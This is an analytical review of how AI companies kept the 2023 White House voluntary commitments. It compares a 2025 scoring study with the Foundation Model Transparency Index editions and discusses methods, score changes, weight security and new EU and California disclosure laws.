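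Meta claimed to have kept the second promise, on information sharing, by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scoring counted this material under the sixth promise, on public reporting, and required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. The White House text does not contain that condition, so Meta's reading is possible, but it would make the second promise largely redundant, because the sixth already requires companies to publish such information. The disagreement had little effect on Meta's score. It still earned three of the four points for information sharing, mainly through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

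Salesforce cited a bug bounty meant to prevent cyber threats that use AI as evidence that it encourages outsiders to find flaws. It received no points because it had not stated that the bounty covered its own AI systems. That score was right given the wording of the promise, which is about weaknesses in those systems. A bounty on ordinary software might help stop an attacker who uses AI, but it would not necessarily reward someone who finds a way round a model's safeguards.

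The authors object more generally that such statements are often vague and come without proof. They worry that the commitments lose their value if each company can judge for itself whether it has kept them.

The researchers praise Anthropic for publishing a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and matched each one to what the company had done. The page also showed where commitments overlapped. For example, Anthropic had agreed to test its models for risks under several sets of commitments. The researchers suggest that every major AI company could keep a similar page. They add that Anthropic's page shows only how the company understood its own promises, and does not establish that it met the White House's standard or the researchers' own.

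### What the authors recommend

Wang and colleagues' first recommendation is to make commitments precise. Each should name a specific goal and state what evidence would be enough to show that a company has reached it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Their own difficulties support this recommendation, since they could not say, for instance, what would count as satisfactory protection of children. But companies may refuse to sign a precise commitment, or may do only what it lists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary commitments need some flexibility, but they think a flexible text can still make clear what companies should do.

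The second is to target commitments at individual companies or at a particular role in the AI industry, such as building models or running platforms. The default points show the need for this, since nobody would have had to decide what score Palantir deserved for protecting weights if the White House had asked only model developers to protect them. The paper cites the commitments against image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in 2024, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

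The paper's third recommendation is that the public should be able to verify what companies have done. It suggests, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it has done to meet each commitment. Such reports would have made the search for evidence much easier, and a company's silence about a commitment would have been stronger evidence that it had failed to meet it. But companies would still be reporting on themselves. For subjects such as weight security, where too much detail could help a thief, an independent auditor with access to confidential information would probably be more useful than a longer public document.

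The paper also calls for these reports to show whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments. A report written six months after signing cannot show that on its own, because a company could list programmes it had been running for years. Each company would also have to record what it was already doing when it signed.

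## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index adds

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of how much AI developers tell the public about their flagship models. Researchers from Stanford and other universities published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. These editions can show whether companies became more or less open over time, which Wang and colleagues' scores cannot, because they examined the sixteen signatories only once. However, comparing the editions is harder than the headline figures suggest. The Index also provides a second assessment of the commitments that involved publishing information.

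### How the Index works

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, including training data, human labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, such as its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The last 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the rules forbid and how outsiders can report flaws.

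The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for disclosing a practice, regardless of whether the researchers approve of the practice. The evidence it uses has changed between editions.

| Edition | Companies | Main evidence | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents collected by the researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
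| December 2025 | 13 | Reports submitted by seven companies, and six written by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

In 2024, companies could use their reports to disclose new information, and they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 therefore came from companies disclosing information when asked directly.

The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford CRFM, which runs the project. The researchers used public documents to write their own reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

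Two researchers independently scored every company for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Their agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.51 for the 2025 study of the White House commitments, when both are corrected for chance in the same way. One likely reason for the higher agreement is that each indicator in the index came with notes on what would earn the point and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.

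The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to the evidence. Scores rose by almost ten points on average. Wang and colleagues describe no such step, so some of their zeros may reflect missing evidence that a company could easily have supplied.

For the six companies that submitted nothing, Wan and colleagues also ran an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. On average, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and it missed material they had found on eight. Much of what the agent found was irrelevant, so the researchers still decided every score. The agent's discovery of material the researchers had missed supports Wang and colleagues' warning that their own search may have missed some documents.

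### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

The average score in 2025 was 40.69, about 17 points lower than in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four of the Index's authors, presents the fall as a real decline, although it mentions that the criteria had changed.

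Most of the fall comes from a change in the companies scored. Five companies left after 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of only five or six points, according to an outside calculation from the published scores.

Two of those nine companies scored higher and seven scored lower. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The other four (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google) each lost fewer than ten points.

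Even these comparisons are shaky, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many were stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of data, and a company that lacked some information could often earn the point by saying so and naming whoever held it.

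The change in evidence also matters. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and those that did not averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores. But whether a company submitted a report can't explain the whole gap. Six indicators give points only for things a company has released publicly, such as its code or terms of use, and on these the companies that submitted reports still scored 4.6 points against 3.5 for the others.

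The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing specific information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta disclosed the type of chips it used but no longer the number, and it published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Some developers clearly became more secretive, but how much more is uncertain because Wan and colleagues' paper gives no separate total for the nine unchanged indicators.

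### Which promises the Index can test

The Index overlaps most with the sixth White House promise, on public reporting. The table matches that promise's contents with the closest 2025 indicators. This matching does not come from the Index, which was not designed to test the promises.

| Part of the sixth promise | Closest indicator in the Index | Companies that earned it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Publishes capability evaluations on release | 12 |
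| Limitations | None of its own, now part of the risk indicators | – |
| Appropriate and inappropriate uses | States permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Safety evaluations | Publishes risk evaluations on release | 4 |
| Societal risks | Lists the risks considered during development | 9 |
| Adversarial testing | Names the outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |

The last two matches are loose. Listing risks is much less than discussing a model's effects on fairness, and a company can name its outside testers without publishing their findings.

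The indicator on risk evaluations is the most useful one here because the companies had promised to publish those evaluations. Among the six signatories in the 2025 edition, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. A missed point is the closest the Index comes to evidence of a broken promise, but it is not proof, because the indicator requires a company to publish its results at the time of release. Stanford HAI notes that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a long delay, which British lawmakers criticized. Google may have lost the point for being late.

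A few indicators touch on other promises. One covers measures against the theft of model weights, and others cover bug bounties and evaluations with governments. Another covers detecting a model's output, but it barely helps check the fifth promise, because that promise excludes text and twelve of the thirteen flagship models produce only text.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes 34 indicators on training data, labour, computing power and the other resources used to build a model, and none of them corresponds to anything in the White House commitments. A company could keep all eight commitments and still score zero on these indicators, so a low total on the Index does not mean that the company broke a commitment.

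### What the Index found on weight security

In the Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent the theft of model weights, whereas 11 of the 16 signatories in the 2025 study scored zero on this. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Index prompting companies to publish more.

However, the two groups of companies are very different, since seven of the thirteen never signed the White House commitments. The published breakdown of scores implies that the eight were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already earned at least one point for weight security in the 2025 study. Of the six signatories that both projects scored, only IBM rose from zero, and Meta still had no points.

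The result supports Wang and colleagues' argument that companies could say more about security with little downside. Anthropic and Google both cited security or commercial secrecy when they refused to disclose other information, yet they shared enough to earn this point.

### Six companies on both scorecards

| Company | 2025 study, total | 2025 study, public reporting | Index 2025, total | Models scored (study, then Index) |
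|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 71% | 35 | o1, o3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 46 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 |
| Google | 77% | 86% | 41 | Gemini 1.0, Gemini 2.5 |
| Amazon | 67% | 86% | 39 | Nova, Nova Premier |
| Meta | 67% | 71% | 31 | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 |
| IBM | 53% | 86% | 95 | Granite 3.0, Granite 3.3 |

(One passage of the 2025 Index paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table fit its published average.)

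Excluding IBM, the Index totals follow the study's scores for public reporting. Anthropic comes first on both, Google and Amazon are in the middle, and OpenAI and Meta are at the bottom. The study's overall totals match the Index much less closely, since OpenAI has the highest overall total. With five companies and two ties, the match with public reporting could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the sixth promise, which covers public reporting, is the part of the study that mainly measures openness.

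Frontier Model Forum members took the top six places in the 2025 study, but the five members in the Index averaged 38, slightly less than the other eight companies. They scored lower than the others on data and computing power and a little higher on policies for the use of their models. Their high scores in the 2025 study are therefore probably due to the specific things the White House asked for rather than a general habit of openness.

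Of the six companies, IBM has the lowest total in the 2025 study and the highest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One reason is that IBM earned all 34 of the Index's points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned at most three each. That accounts for at least 31 points of its lead over either company. Those disclosures could not have helped IBM in the 2025 study, where it scored zero on red-teaming, weight security and third-party reporting.

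The two projects also treated similar evidence differently. IBM did not get the 2025 study's point for safety evaluations because it lacked CBRN results, but Wan and colleagues gave it the point for risk evaluations. They quote results for Granite 3.0, the model family the 2025 study had scored, on harms such as deception, discrimination and violence. Anthropic earned both points for bounties in the 2025 study but none in the Index, because it had not published key terms of its programme.

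IBM answered the questions it was sent. In the 2025 study, it had no point for a bug bounty, and none for protecting weights because it sold security services to clients without clearly saying that it used them for its own models. It earned both points in the 2025 Index. IBM may have introduced these measures in the meantime, or it may have described what it was already doing. If it was already doing both, it received two zeros in the 2025 study for measures it had in place but had not clearly disclosed.

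### Objections to the Index

Google's main objection is commercial. It told the researchers that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's size, design and data, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic gave a similar but shorter answer for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary.

Wan and colleagues reply that companies differ too much for outside pressure to explain their secrecy. They argue that if IBM can disclose everything about how it built its model, secrecy is largely a choice. This is only partly convincing. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and a rival would probably learn less of value from how Granite was built than from how Gemini was. But Google's objection is weak for risk evaluations, which Google could publish without revealing how much computing power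 it used.

The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses, though one company declined to take part because it said this sort of transparency did not suit such firms. Business customers may want more information than consumers do, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a different reason to complain. Outsiders can test these models for themselves, yet releasing the weights directly earns only one point out of 100. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, far below Writer, which keeps its flagship model's weights closed. Wan and colleagues reply that weights reveal little about a model's training data or how a company assesses risks. That is a good reason to rely on the Index when checking whether a company published the reports it promised, but a researcher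 looking for dangerous behaviour may learn more from the weights than from several reports. The Index does not put open developers at a disadvantage overall, since the five in the 2025 edition averaged 50 and the other eight companies about 35.

A more serious weakness is that the Index allows companies to earn points by explaining why they lack data. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, yet Writer scored 100% and IBM 80% on usage data. Both had explained that they lacked information from the businesses deploying their models. An explanation is more honest than silence, but the public still doesn't get the numbers. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all thirteen reports, so readers can at least see what each company wrote.

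Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no researchers in common. Wan and colleagues disclose that Klyman joined Google in October 2025. They say that all scores were final before then, that he took no further part, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. They also disclose that the Stanford centre and institute behind the Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, which they say did not affect the scores.

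### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The White House had not asked companies to disclose anything about training data. The Act's rules for these developers took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties for breaches from 2 August 2026.

Beyond that, the Act requires little disclosure to the public. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which Bommasani helped to write. The code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation they prepare. When the 2025 Index came out, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and OpenAI had signed the code in full. Meta had not, but it must still publish the summary of training data.

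Wan and colleagues matched their training data indicators to the EU's template for training data summaries, and they expect scores to rise from the 2026 edition. Such a rise would be evidence that the EU law works, but would provide little evidence about whether companies keep voluntary promises.

California has also passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Stanford HAI, both California and the EU now require transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. This requirement is much closer to the sixth promise than a summary of training data is, and it gives companies a stronger case that regulation has released them from that promise.
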